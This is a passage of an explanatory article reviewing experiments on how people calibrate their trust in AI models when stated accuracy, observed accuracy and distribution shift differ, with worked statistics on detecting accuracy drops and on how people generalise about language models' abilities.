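|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.1% | 90.0% | 73.2% |
| 1% | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| 10% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| 50% | 85.6% | 54.6% |

After seeing the model get 16 of 20 cases right, most people should still estimate its accuracy at close to 90%. After seeing 11 of 20, anyone who had thought a shift even 1% likely should mostly abandon the stated figure. The assumption that a shifted model could have any accuracy is crude, and it matters most for the score of 16. If you thought a shift would lower the accuracy to exactly 80%, that score would be 2.4 times as likely after a shift as without one, so it would be evidence for a shift.

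The same model gives a benchmark for the groups in the experiments. The last column of this table assumes that participants thought a shift 10% likely:

| Stated accuracy | Correct in the first 20 | Estimate from pooling with 500 cases | Estimate allowing for a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16 | 60.8% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 16 | 89.6% | 89.3% |
| 50% | 11 | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| 60% | 11 | 59.8% | 59.8% |
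| 90% | 11 | 88.7% | 54.9% |
| 60% | 20 | 61.5% | 95.2% |
| 90% | 20 | 90.4% | 90.2% |

In the first experiment, the model got 16 of 20. By either calculation, people who had read 90% should still have rated it far above people who had read 60%: at least 27 of the original 30 points should have remained. The actual differences in behaviour shrank by about half. This is not anchoring, and people may even have given the stated figure too little weight. (Somebody who thought a shift as likely as not would keep a gap of about 16 points, which is close to half, so the participants may just have been suspicious.)

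When the model got 11 of 20 right, allowing for a shift removes the advantage of a stated 90% over a stated 60% and even slightly reverses it. Yin and colleagues found no detectable difference, so there is no sign of anchoring here either. In the third experiment, people who had read 90% followed the model more than people who had read 50%, even after both groups had seen 55%. Some of that difference is justified, because the benchmark is 54.9% for the first group and 50.1% for the second. It is hard to tell whether the difference was larger than it should have been, because a switch fraction can't be converted directly into an estimate of accuracy.

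The best evidence for anchoring comes from people who saw the model get a perfect score. A model that is right 60% of the time has a 0.004% chance of getting 20 out of 20, so a perfect score contradicts a stated 60% about as strongly as 11 out of 20 contradicts a stated 90%. People who had read 60% should have concluded that the figure did not apply. Yet they still followed the model less than people who had read 90%, and the difference seems to have hardly shrunk, judging by the p-values for the same people before and after feedback (1.7 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁶). They may have thought that a model can do worse than its test accuracy but not better. But even someone who saw only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the stated figure did not apply should have ended up estimating about 80%.

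In these experiments, people seem to have kept believing a stated accuracy that was too low, but to have fairly readily given up one that was too high. When a model's accuracy has dropped, the figure its users were given is too high. The experiments give little evidence that these users would stay anchored to it, provided that somebody shows them the drop.

How often people follow a model is a weak measure of how accurate they believe it to be. Someone who is right 60% of the time and can't tell which of their answers are good should always adopt the answer of a more accurate model, whether that model is right 75% or 95% of the time. Biswas and colleagues used a more direct measure in their reanalysis of an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 7,200 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated,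 from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. On average, their ratings moved about half as far as they should have under the benchmark formula (a slope of 0.494, where 1 would be a perfect match).

In that average, 67.3% of the reports did not move at all, and the rest moved nearly as far as they should have, with a slope of 0.949. Averaged together, they look like anchoring on an initial belief. Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that the people whose reports moved learned perfectly, since selecting only those reports is bound to raise the slope. People whose reports did not move may still have learned something, but rounded their answer or not bothered to move the slider for a small change. Reports were more likely to move when the outcome was further from what the person expected. The halved differences in the speed-dating experiment could come from a similar mixture,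 with some people dropping the stated figure and others ignoring the feedback screen.

The opposite mistake to anchoring is reading too much into a few cases. In 1971 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a tendency to treat small samples as highly representative of the population they come from. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people sequences of eight successes and failures and asked whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. Everyone saw the same sequences, but some were told they came from an AI (ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot) predicting share prices, some from a human forecaster, and some from dice. A higher success rate raised expectations most for the human, less for the AI, and least for the dice. Eight outcomes were therefore enough to change what people expected of a language model. The experiment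 didn't include a stated accuracy, so it can't show whether people would have relied more on that or on the outcomes they saw.

### Adding the model's confidence

Many models also give each prediction a *confidence score*, an estimate of the probability that it is right. A user might sensibly pay more attention to this score than to the model's average accuracy. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, tested this by adding confidence scores to the speed-dating task. Their 1,224 participants again did two phases of twenty tasks with a feedback screen in between. Each person had a model with a stated accuracy of 60% or 90%, an observed accuracy of 55% or 95% in the first phase, and confidence scores either all between 0.5 and 0.8 or all between 0.8 and 1. In the second phase, everybody saw the same yes-or-no predictions, along with their model's confidence scores and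 a reminder of its stated and observed accuracy.

Before feedback, people still followed the model more when its stated accuracy was 90% rather than 60%, despite the confidence scores. For example, among people whose model was getting 55% of the tasks right, which they didn't yet know, the switch fraction was 5.5 percentage points higher for those told 90%.

The next table gives the effects after feedback as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. "Belief" is how likely participants thought each prediction was to be right, on average.

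| Comparison | Belief | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy, 90% against 60% | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Observed accuracy, 95% against 55% | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Confidence, high against low | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on what people did. The comparison slightly favors observed accuracy, because its two levels were 40 points apart and those of stated accuracy only 30, but this can't account for a fourfold difference in the switch fraction. Participants were influenced more by accuracy on twenty cases than by accuracy on what they had read was "a large data set". Rechkemmer and Yin see a risk of irrationality in this, since a score on so few cases may not reflect a model's overall performance.

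They also found that a higher stated accuracy made people switch more only if the observed accuracy was high too. This matches the second experiment of 2019. The benchmark calculation again suggests that people were too slow to revise a low figure upwards. After seeing 19 correct answers out of 20, someone who had read 60% and thought a shift 10% likely should have estimated 88%, only slightly below the 90% for someone who had read 90%.

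The model's confidence scores strongly influenced how accurate people said the predictions were, but not whether they followed them. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that this, too, could be a kind of anchoring. Participants saw the confidence score as a number between 0 and 1 and then stated their own belief on the same scale, so the score was a convenient starting point. If so, their stated beliefs partly reflect the score they were shown, and the switch fraction is a better measure of what they thought of the model.

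It was reasonable to ignore the confidence scores in this experiment, because the researchers had paired high and low confidence equally with good and bad performance. Some participants saw a model that was always at least 80% confident but was right 55% of the time. Confidence scores can be more useful when they match how often a model is right, although a distribution shift can disrupt that match.

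### How the design shaped the results

All the speed-dating participants were laypeople making predictions with no consequences for anybody. Yin and colleagues point out that doctors making life-or-death decisions might behave differently. The small effect of pay doesn't settle this, because $4 is a much smaller stake than a patient's life. Experts might also be better able to judge a model. The average participant in the 2022 experiment was right on only 53.6% of the first twenty tasks without help, so most had little knowledge to check the model's predictions against.

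The feedback screen showed participants the model's observed accuracy as a percentage, so they didn't have to find the right answers or count the errors themselves. Users of a real system would have to do both, often without ever learning the right answers. Anything these experiments show about people's willingness to revise a stated accuracy therefore applies to people who already knew the observed one.

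The display in Yin and colleagues' 2019 study may have favoured the stated accuracy, since they repeated it with every prediction and describe no similar reminder of the observed accuracy. Rechkemmer and Yin repeated both, which may be one reason observed accuracy was so dominant in their results, although they did not test this.

The gap between the two accuracies was also artificial. The population had not changed. Instead, the researchers chose tasks on which the model happened to be right 55%, 80%, 95% or 100% of the time, and the speed daters would not have looked unusual to participants. In a real shift, the cases may look different, as when a photograph classifier is given cartoons, and this could make users suspicious earlier.

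The choice of tasks also determined whether participants were right to believe the feedback screen. In the first two experiments of 2019, the model was as accurate in the second phase as in the first, so the observed accuracy was the right one to use. In the third experiment, and in 2022, the model was right on 80% of the second twenty tasks regardless of its accuracy in the first phase. Somebody who had read 90% and then seen 55% would have done better to stick with the 90%. Participants couldn't know which situation they were in, so the experiments are good evidence of which figure people use but can't show whether people use the right one.

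Yin and colleagues followed people over no more than forty tasks, so their results don't show how long people would take to detect a large gap between stated and observed accuracy over weeks or months of use.

### Language models

Most people now meet AI as a chatbot that can argue for its answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, write that no earlier study of persuasion by language models had systematically varied either the stated or the observed accuracy. They varied the observed accuracy without telling participants how accurate the model was. Their study therefore does not repeat the 2019 experiments, but it does test whether people who see a language model's track record learn from it.

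The participants, psychology students, first answered thirty questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two options. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a 2025 OpenAI model, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the students answered again and learned the correct answer. On the fifth question, the model always disagreed with the student's original answer.

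In the first experiment, with 123 students, 95% of those whose assistant had answered the first four questions correctly adopted its answer to the fifth. The figure was 80% when the assistant had been right half the time and 61% when it had always been wrong. The track record mattered, but even in the last group most students adopted the assistant's answer, partly because they were very unsure about the fifth question. Jones and colleagues estimate that students would have changed their answers about 40% of the time by chance alone.

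In another experiment, the fifth question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had received feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer if the assistant had been right on the previous four questions, and 21% did so if it had been wrong on all four. The good track record misled students, and it was weak evidence of reliability, because someone guessing between two options gets four in a row right one time in sixteen.

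The assistant's arguments also made a difference. Among students who saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer, 25% followed an assistant with a good record and 6% followed one with a bad record, both far below the figures for conversations. The speed-dating models similarly gave only a yes or no with a percentage. If a chatbot's users respond to its arguments as well as its record, seeing its poor accuracy may protect them less than it protected the 2019 participants. In the experiment with students, those who had received no feedback were no less likely to follow the assistant that had always been wrong.

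## Whether people notice a drop that nobody reports

Without a feedback screen like the one in the speed-dating experiments, users have to either count the model's errors themselves or judge it by something other than how often it is right.

### Counting errors

Suppose a user does learn every outcome. The hypothetical model from earlier has a stated accuracy of 90%, but its accuracy in use is 78% because 40% of the cases are out-of-distribution. How many cases does the user need to see before they can tell? It depends on how often they are willing to be wrong. A common choice is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm about a model that is still 90% accurate, and to ask for an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real. The usual approximation for the number of cases n is then

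n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the stated accuracy and p₁ the accuracy in use. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the standard normal curve that leave 5% and 20% in the tail. With 90% and 78%, the two terms in the numerator come to 0.493 and 0.349. Dividing their sum by 0.12 gives 7.02, whose square is 49.2, so the user needs about 50 cases.

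The user could count the errors in 50 cases and treat nine or more as a sign that accuracy has dropped. This test would give a false alarm 5.8% of the time if the model were still 90% accurate, and would detect a drop to 78% accuracy 80% of the time.

The number of cases depends heavily on the size of the drop:

| Accuracy in use | Cases needed to detect a drop from 90% |
|---|---|
| 87% | about 670 |
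| 85% | about 250 |
| 78% | about 50 |
| 70% | about 20 |
| 60% | about 10 |

Users can detect a drop much sooner if they can tell which cases are out-of-distribution. If 10% of cases are out-of-distribution and the model is 60% accurate on those, its overall accuracy is 87%. A user who keeps a single tally needs about 670 cases to detect the drop. A user who tallies the out-of-distribution cases separately needs only about ten of them, which takes roughly 100 cases in total. But sorting the cases this way requires some idea of what was in the training data.

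In the speed-dating experiments, people saw 20 cases before the feedback screen, which is too few to detect a drop to 78% reliably. A user who raises the alarm at five or more errors in 20 will catch the drop only 46% of the time. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. Someone who repeats the 50-case check on every new batch has about an even chance of at least one false alarm in the first twelve batches, even if nothing has changed.

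Hardly anyone does this arithmetic at work. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied how well people detect a change by intuition. Participants watched a series of red and blue balls that came from one of two sources with different mixes of colours. The source could switch at some point, and after each ball participants estimated the probability that it had. They knew both mixes and the probability of a switch, so Massey and Wu could compare each estimate with the correct one.

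People paid a lot of attention to the balls and too little to the process that produced them. They overreacted most when switches were rare and the two sources had such similar mixes that each ball carried little information. They underreacted most when switches were common and the mixes were very different.

One prediction from a model is usually weak evidence of whether its accuracy has dropped. If accuracy drops from 90% to 78%, an error becomes 2.2 times as likely (22% instead of 10%), and a correct answer becomes only slightly less likely. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance of such a drop and then saw three errors in a row should still put the chance at only about 10%. Massey and Wu found that people overreact when signals are weak and shifts are rare, so some users may abandon a good model after a short run of bad luck. Users may react too slowly when shifts are frequent and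 large, for example if a company keeps moving a model to new sites and its accuracy collapses at some of them. Both expectations about users extrapolate from experiments with coloured balls, and users of a real model know neither how often shifts occur nor how large they tend to be.

People often don't know the outcomes either. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) mentions long-term investment and college admissions as areas where it can take a long time before anyone can judge a model. If a court uses a model to predict whether defendants will reoffend within two years, and it sees ten defendants a week, it has 50 cases after five weeks but has to wait another two years for the last outcome. Some outcomes are never known, such as how an applicant would have done at a college that rejected them on a model's advice.

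### Judging the model by agreement

A user who doesn't learn the outcomes can still see whether the model agrees with them. Psychologists have found that people tend to regard their own judgment as objective and to discount advisers who disagree with them. Lu and Yin suspected that people treat models the same way, and in particular that they judge a model by how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about.

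Lu and Yin tested this with the speed-dating task. In a pilot study, 315 people predicted the outcomes of a sample of 214 dates and rated how confident they were. Lu and Yin then picked 20 dates that had among the highest average confidence and on which at least 80% of people had given the same answer. The majority was right on 14 of these and wrong on 6, so people can be wrong even when they are confident and mostly agree.

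Lu and Yin then made up the predictions of three models, all of which were right on exactly 14 of the 20 dates but agreed with the majority to different degrees:

| Model | Agreed with the majority, of 20 | Right where the majority was right, of 14 | Right where the majority was wrong, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| Medium agreement | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Low agreement | 8 | 8 | 6 |

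The high-agreement model made every one of the majority's mistakes. The low-agreement model made none of them, but made six others.

In the first experiment, 301 new participants each worked through the 20 dates with one of the models and received no feedback. They then did ten more tasks, chosen because people in the pilot had felt unsure about them. All three models gave identical predictions on these ten tasks and were right 70% of the time.

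People who had used the high-agreement model followed it more on the uncertain tasks than people who had used the low-agreement model. The difference was moderate, with a Cohen's d of 0.49 for the switch fraction and 0.34 for the agreement fraction. The high-agreement group also thought their model was more accurate, competent and reliable, although both models had been equally accurate. Higher earlier agreement went with more reliance both where the model was right and where it was wrong.

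Agreement is not a worthless signal, however. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and the user's errors are independent of the model's. If the user is right with probability h and the model with probability a, they agree with probability

h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − a)

When the model's accuracy falls by one point, agreement falls by 2h − 1 points. For a user who is always right, agreement is the same thing as accuracy. For a user who is right 70% of the time, a drop in the model's accuracy from 90% to 78% lowers agreement by less than 5 points, from 66% to 61.2%. The formula from the previous subsection then gives the number of cases this user needs to detect the drop:

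| User's own accuracy | Agreement before the drop | Agreement after the drop | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 78% | about 50 |
| 95% | 86% | 75.2% | about 75 |
| 70% | 66% | 61.2% | about 610 |
| 60% | 58% | 55.6% | about 2,600 |

It therefore makes sense for users to concentrate on cases they feel sure about, provided they really are more accurate on those. The majority answer in the pilot was right on only 70% of the confident tasks that Lu and Yin chose, so 20 such tasks would be nearly useless for detecting a drop of this size. Agreement is an even worse signal if the user and the model tend to make the same mistakes, because the model can then agree with the user more often while being right less often.

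Distribution shift causes a further problem. Suppose a user feels sure about familiar cases, and is right on 95% of them, but feels unsure about unfamiliar ones. Suppose also that the familiar cases resemble the training data, which seems likely when the user and the developers learned from the same sort of cases. If the model is 90% accurate on the familiar cases, it agrees with the user on 86% of them. That figure stays the same when unfamiliar cases start to arrive, even if the model is only 60% or 40% accurate on those. The user's main evidence about the model is this agreement, which comes only from cases where the model still works. They then apply the resulting trust to the unfamiliar cases, where they feel unsure and the model is least accurate.

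Lu and Yin's experiment had the same structure, with tasks people felt confident about followed by tasks they felt unsure about, but the model's accuracy stayed at 70% in both phases. It shows that people carry trust over from one kind of case to the other. Any estimate of how much harm this would do after a real drop is an inference from that result.

People can notice an unreported drop if they feel sure about the unfamiliar cases. For example, people who used the cat-and-dog classifier on cartoons could easily tell the animals apart, so they would see every mistake, and about ten cartoons would be enough to reveal a drop from 90% to 60%. Lu and Yin's third experiment, which varied how confident people were when they agreed and disagreed with the model, gives some support to the idea that people respond to such mistakes. Disagreement on a case people felt sure about lowered their reliance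 on the model, but only if they had also felt sure about most of the cases where they agreed with it. Lu and Yin don't regard judging a model by one's own answers as simply a mistake, but they warn that people who don't know their own biases may rely too much on a model that shares them and too little on one that would correct them.

In the second experiment, 466 people again used models that agreed with them often or seldom, but after the first 20 tasks they learned that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. From then on, the observed accuracy significantly affected how much they relied on the model, and agreement no longer did. This fits the previous section's finding that people readily use an observed accuracy when they are given one. But someone who has just read that the model got 80% right may stop paying attention to confident disagreements, which could be the first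 sign that its accuracy has fallen. Lu and Yin make a similar point about people overlooking the information in their disagreements with a model, although they didn't test what happens when accuracy drops after the feedback.

### What people do with unfamiliar cases

People may not need to track a model's record if they can tell when a case looks unusual and trust the model less on it. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, reasoned that distribution shift probably affects people less than it affects models, so people should be better at spotting a model's mistakes on cases unlike its training data. They also argued that earlier experiments had given people little chance to show this, because researchers had usually split one dataset at random into training and test cases that resembled each other.

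The experiment used three datasets. Two concern *recidivism*, or reoffending. ICPSR holds records of 40,551 people arrested in the United States between 1990 and 2009, and the task is to predict whether a defendant released before trial will be rearrested or fail to appear in court. The researchers left out defendants who stayed in jail because nobody knows what they would have done if released. COMPAS covers 7,214 defendants, and the task is to predict whether they will reoffend within two years. The third dataset, BIOS, has 205,360 short biographies from the web, and the task is to tell whether each person is a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

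For each dataset, Liu, Lai and Tan trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each feature of a case. They created the shift by withholding some cases from training. They trained the ICPSR model only on defendants aged 25 or over and the COMPAS model only on those aged 26 or over, so younger defendants were out-of-distribution. They trained the BIOS model only on biographies of at least 281 characters, or about 45 words, so shorter ones were out-of-distribution. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower out-of-distribution in the two recidivism tasks and about 7 points lower for biographies. The researchers looked for the split that gave the largest difference and then chose the most different of five random samples, so these drops are not typical of what withholding such cases would do.

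Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk studied a few training examples with the correct answers. Each of them then judged ten in-distribution and ten out-of-distribution cases. For each case, they saw the model's prediction and coloured highlights of the features that had contributed to it.

In both recidivism tasks, people agreed with the model less often on out-of-distribution cases, and they also agreed less often with its wrong predictions. For biographies, however, they agreed with it more often on out-of-distribution cases, where it was less accurate.

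The recidivism result is weaker evidence that people noticed something than it appears. People working without help were right about 60% of the time on in-distribution cases. By the formula above, a person with that accuracy who completely ignored the model would still agree with it about 2 points less often if its accuracy fell by 10 points. The lower agreement with wrong predictions is harder to explain without noticing, but there is a possible explanation. A model trained on no young defendants may make mistakes that have little to do with the mistakes people make, and people would then disagree with more of its errors even if they gave it as much attention as before. A switch fraction would help to separate these explanations, but people saw the prediction along with the case and so had no first answer to switch from.

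The accuracy of people working with the model is also ambiguous evidence of whether they noticed the drop. On in-distribution cases, people with the model's help tended to do worse than the model alone in all three tasks. On out-of-distribution cases in the recidivism tasks, they occasionally did slightly better than it did alone, but the model was also less accurate on those cases. Its in-distribution accuracy was 68.4% for ICPSR and 65.5% for COMPAS, so a drop of 10 points would put it at about 58% and 55%. If people on their own were still right 60% of the time, they could have beaten it by several points by ignoring it. Their small, occasional advantage suggests that they were still following it a good deal.

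Some people also saw *interactive explanations*, which let them change a defendant's details or delete words from a biography and watch how the prediction changed. Liu, Lai and Tan hoped this would help people spot faulty reasoning. It did not measurably improve accuracy, but people found the model's help more useful in both recidivism tasks. In a follow-up study, people who had used the interactive version tended to focus on a defendant's age, race and similar traits, and they were worse at identifying what most influenced the model's predictions. They were also wrong more often when they disagreed with the model. If people feel better informed but reject the wrong predictions, their sense that they understand the model is poor evidence that they would notice a drop in its accuracy.

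Another study from the same year, *You'd Better Stop!* by Chiang and Yin (2021), looked at how people rely on models under covariate shift. It also found that people relied on the model more where it performed worse, in this case out-of-distribution, a result that *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, describes as surprising. The reason seems to be that people thought they themselves did worse on those cases. They may have noticed that the cases were harder, doubted their own judgment, and turned to the model for help.

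This would also explain the biography results. A 30-word biography contains fewer clues than an 80-word one, for both the reader and the model, so people probably had weaker opinions about the short ones and were more willing to accept an answer. But a young defendant's record has the same seven entries as an older defendant's, so the task looks no harder, and people may even have had firmer views about young offenders. On this account, whether people follow a model more or less after a shift depends much more on how the shift affects their own confidence than on how it affects the model's accuracy, which they can't see. As far as the published comparisons show, neither study tested this directly, and the two experiments used different tasks, so their results could differ for other reasons.

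Users can be right to follow a model more on cases where it is less accurate. Suppose a user is right on 85% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones, while the model is right on 90% and 60%. The model is 30 points less accurate on unfamiliar cases, but its advantage over the user grows from 5 points to 10, so the user gains more by following it there. In BIOS, the model was about 20 points more accurate than people on long biographies. If people did no better on short ones, the model was still at least 13 points ahead after its 7-point drop, and they were right to rely on it. In the recidivism tasks, the model had been only about 7 points ahead, so a 10-point drop could have eliminated its advantage, and people agreed with it less. In all three tasks, agreement changed in roughly the direction that would have helped, although the automatic effect described above could explain part of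 this.

So a change in how much people rely on the model for unfamiliar cases doesn't prove whether they noticed the drop. An experiment could test this by asking people to estimate both the model's accuracy and their own on familiar and unfamiliar cases. Without such estimates, the safest reading is that people respond to how difficult a case seems. This would protect them from a drop only when the cases that are hard for the model look strange to them and they still feel able to judge those cases themselves.

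*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* raises the problem in a different setting, where people decide in advance which kinds of case to hand over to a model. The researchers expected the kinds that suit the model to be harder to identify out-of-distribution, because its behaviour there is more likely to rest on accidental patterns. If so, users can't easily fix the problem by sorting cases in advance, and may need the system to warn them about individual cases.

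### Expertise and the timing of errors

The crowdworkers in these studies knew little about speed dating or criminal records. Professionals have more knowledge to check a prediction against. According to the agreement table, someone who is right 95% of the time can detect the same drop in the AI's accuracy with about an eighth as many cases as someone who is right 70% of the time.

In *Empirically Derived Evaluation Requirements for Responsible Deployments of AI in Safety-Critical Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to assess ten historical patient cases and recognise which patients were close to an emergency. Participants had help from AI tools that offered recommendations, explanations or both. Every tool improved their performance over working without it when the AI was most correct, and worsened it when the AI was most misleading.

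So their training did not reliably protect them from a bad prediction, even though they had the patient's data in front of them. The study measured whether people can recognise a misleading prediction when they see one, which isn't quite the same as noticing a drop in a model's accuracy. Ten cases are too few to detect anything but a very large drop, and the cases the researchers chose included some on which the AI did badly. Nearly all the participants were students, so the results are also weak evidence about experienced nurses, who might be better at this.

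When a model makes its errors also seems to affect how much people trust it. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust and the Impact of First Impressions with Intelligent Systems*, had people review the output of an image classifier with a fixed overall accuracy. Some saw most of its errors at the beginning and others saw them at the end. People who knew the subject and saw the errors early formed a bad impression, and their trust stayed lower, while those who started with correct answers adjusted their trust as they went along. People who didn't know the subject relied on the classifier too much because they couldn't recognise its errors.

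When a model works well for months before a shift, its errors come late. If these results apply to that case, this is the better order for expert users, who would start with well-founded trust and lower it when the errors appear. It doesn't help novices, because they don't notice the errors. But the experiment covered a single session, and after months of good performance an expert may have stopped checking.

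Seeing a model's errors early can also do harm if the model is good. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) describes an experiment with 234 participants in which people critically examined a model in a debugging exercise before using it. The exercise did not make reliance more appropriate. People relied on the model less afterwards, and the researchers suggest that this was because they had seen its weaknesses so early. If the model's accuracy later dropped, someone who already distrusted it might appear to have noticed the drop when they had not.

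Anyone whose impression of a model resembles an average over everything they have seen will also be slower to notice a drop the longer the model worked well before it, because the earlier cases keep the average up. Suppose a user has seen 200 cases at 90% accuracy before the model's accuracy drops to 78%. After 50 more cases, a count started at the drop would have an 80% chance of revealing it, but the model's overall accuracy would still be 87.6% on average. It would take about 143 cases after the drop for the overall figure to fall to 85%. Counting only the latest 50 cases avoids this problem, but somebody has to keep that count and obtain the correct answers.

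## Expecting a score on one task to hold on another

A count of a model's recent errors is a useful guide to the next case only if that case resembles the ones counted. A speed-dating classifier does one job, so its next case is usually another speed date. But a language model may draft an email and then check a contract, and a good record on emails is weak evidence of how well it checks contracts.

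A general-purpose model also has no single population of cases to test it on. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives the example of a business owner who wants a language model to answer client emails. No established benchmark covers that job, so the owner has to guess whether a model's score on another task will hold for this one.

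The earlier formula for accuracy in use had two kinds of case. With n kinds of task it becomes

accuracy in use = h₁a₁ + h₂a₂ + … + hₙaₙ

where aₖ is the model's accuracy on task k and hₖ is that task's share of everything the user asks. A hospital doesn't choose which patients fall ill, but a chatbot's user chooses what to ask, and the choice depends on what they believe the model can do. A mistaken belief can therefore cause a distribution shift by itself.

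It can even make a better model less accurate in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Someone who correctly sees the first model's limits uses it only for arithmetic and always gets a right answer. Someone who concludes that the second model can do all mathematics, and asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, gets a right answer 67% of the time. (They also get twice as many right answers in total, if they ask as much arithmetic as the first user. They are worse off only if a wrong answer costs more than a right one is worth.)

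### Generalising from one answer

Vafa and colleagues call the way people make such guesses the *human generalization function*. To measure it, they asked people on Prolific, a paid survey website, how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each person how a model had answered a different question and let them revise the estimate. The survey never named the model. The researchers collected 18,972 of these before-and-after estimates. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (tasks that language models had found difficult).

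For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used mostly those in later rounds. BERT predicted fairly well whether somebody would revise their estimate, with an AUROC of 0.81 on new pairs, against 0.60 for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT also predicted more revisions after a wrong answer than after a right one. For example, a right answer to a basic question about colour would hardly affect expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong one probably would.

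The researchers then used BERT's predictions as a stand-in for people and compared them with the real answers of eight language models. Their score rewards expecting success where a model succeeds and doubting it where it fails, with extra weight α on the failures. A user for whom a wrong answer costs α times what a right one gains should use the model only when its chance of being right exceeds α/(1 + α). That is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The table gives the score for three of the models, and higher is better:

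| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. This is probably because a capable model usually gets the first question right, so people raise their expectations, even for questions it will get wrong. For instance, after people saw Llama-2 correctly track the players' positions in one puzzle about a football team, they became more confident that it would solve another with almost the same wording, but it failed.

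However, this does not show that GPT-4 would do more harm than Alpaca. At the 99% threshold, almost all the weight is on the questions a model got wrong, so the score is close to people's average doubt that the model would answer those questions correctly. People expected a success rate of slightly over 60% on the questions each model got wrong, for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. The researchers divide each score by the weight of the model's right and wrong answers, so making fewer errors does not in itself raise the score. Suppose a weak model is wrong on 60 questions in 100 and a strong one on 20, and users accept 61% of the weak model's wrong answers and 63% of the strong model's. They accept about 37 wrong answers from the weak model and 13 from the strong one.

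The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is also small, and it comes from 500 sampled question pairs and a model's predictions of what people would believe. The safer conclusion is that people were no better at guessing where GPT-4 would fail than where much weaker models would. That can still be dangerous if someone uses GPT-4 for a new, riskier kind of task because it succeeded at others.

### Projecting human difficulty

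Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose an explanation for how people make these guesses. People assume that a person who can solve hard problems in a subject can solve the easy ones too, and they apply the same reasoning to AI. The two economists call this *human projection*. In their theory, a user imagines that the AI has a single level of ability in a subject, and judges how hard each task is for it by the formula

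perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection).

One study tested whether questions that are hard for people are also hard for ChatGPT (version 3.5, from August 2023). It used 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test, and defined a question's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% of the questions right. It got about a fifth wrong at every level of difficulty, and difficulty explained only 0.2% of the variation in its performance.

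The researchers then asked 911 people to estimate ChatGPT's chance of getting various questions right, and 222 others to do the same for a randomly chosen person. For every 10-point increase in difficulty, estimates fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and 7 points for the person. People expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest. Their average estimate was 80%, which almost exactly matched its real accuracy. They would therefore have learned almost nothing from an accurate published score, because their mistake was about which questions ChatGPT would get wrong. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) also reports that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks, though it is about efficiency, not accuracy.

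Projection also affects what people learn from a single answer. Participants next saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on an easy or a hard question, then revised their estimate for another hard question. In regression estimates, success on a hard question raised expectations about 13 points more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy question lowered them about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. Neither difference was justified, because ChatGPT's performance was unrelated to how hard the questions were for humans. People would be most likely to overrate evidence such as a high score on a difficult exam, which amounts to many successes on hard questions.

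Dreyfuss and Raux prove that under full projection, users can't learn from feedback, however much they get, that the AI's strengths are unlike a person's. A user who sees the AI beat people at hard tasks concludes that it is more able than people and must beat them at easy tasks too, so using it only for hard tasks or only for easy ones is never a stable choice.

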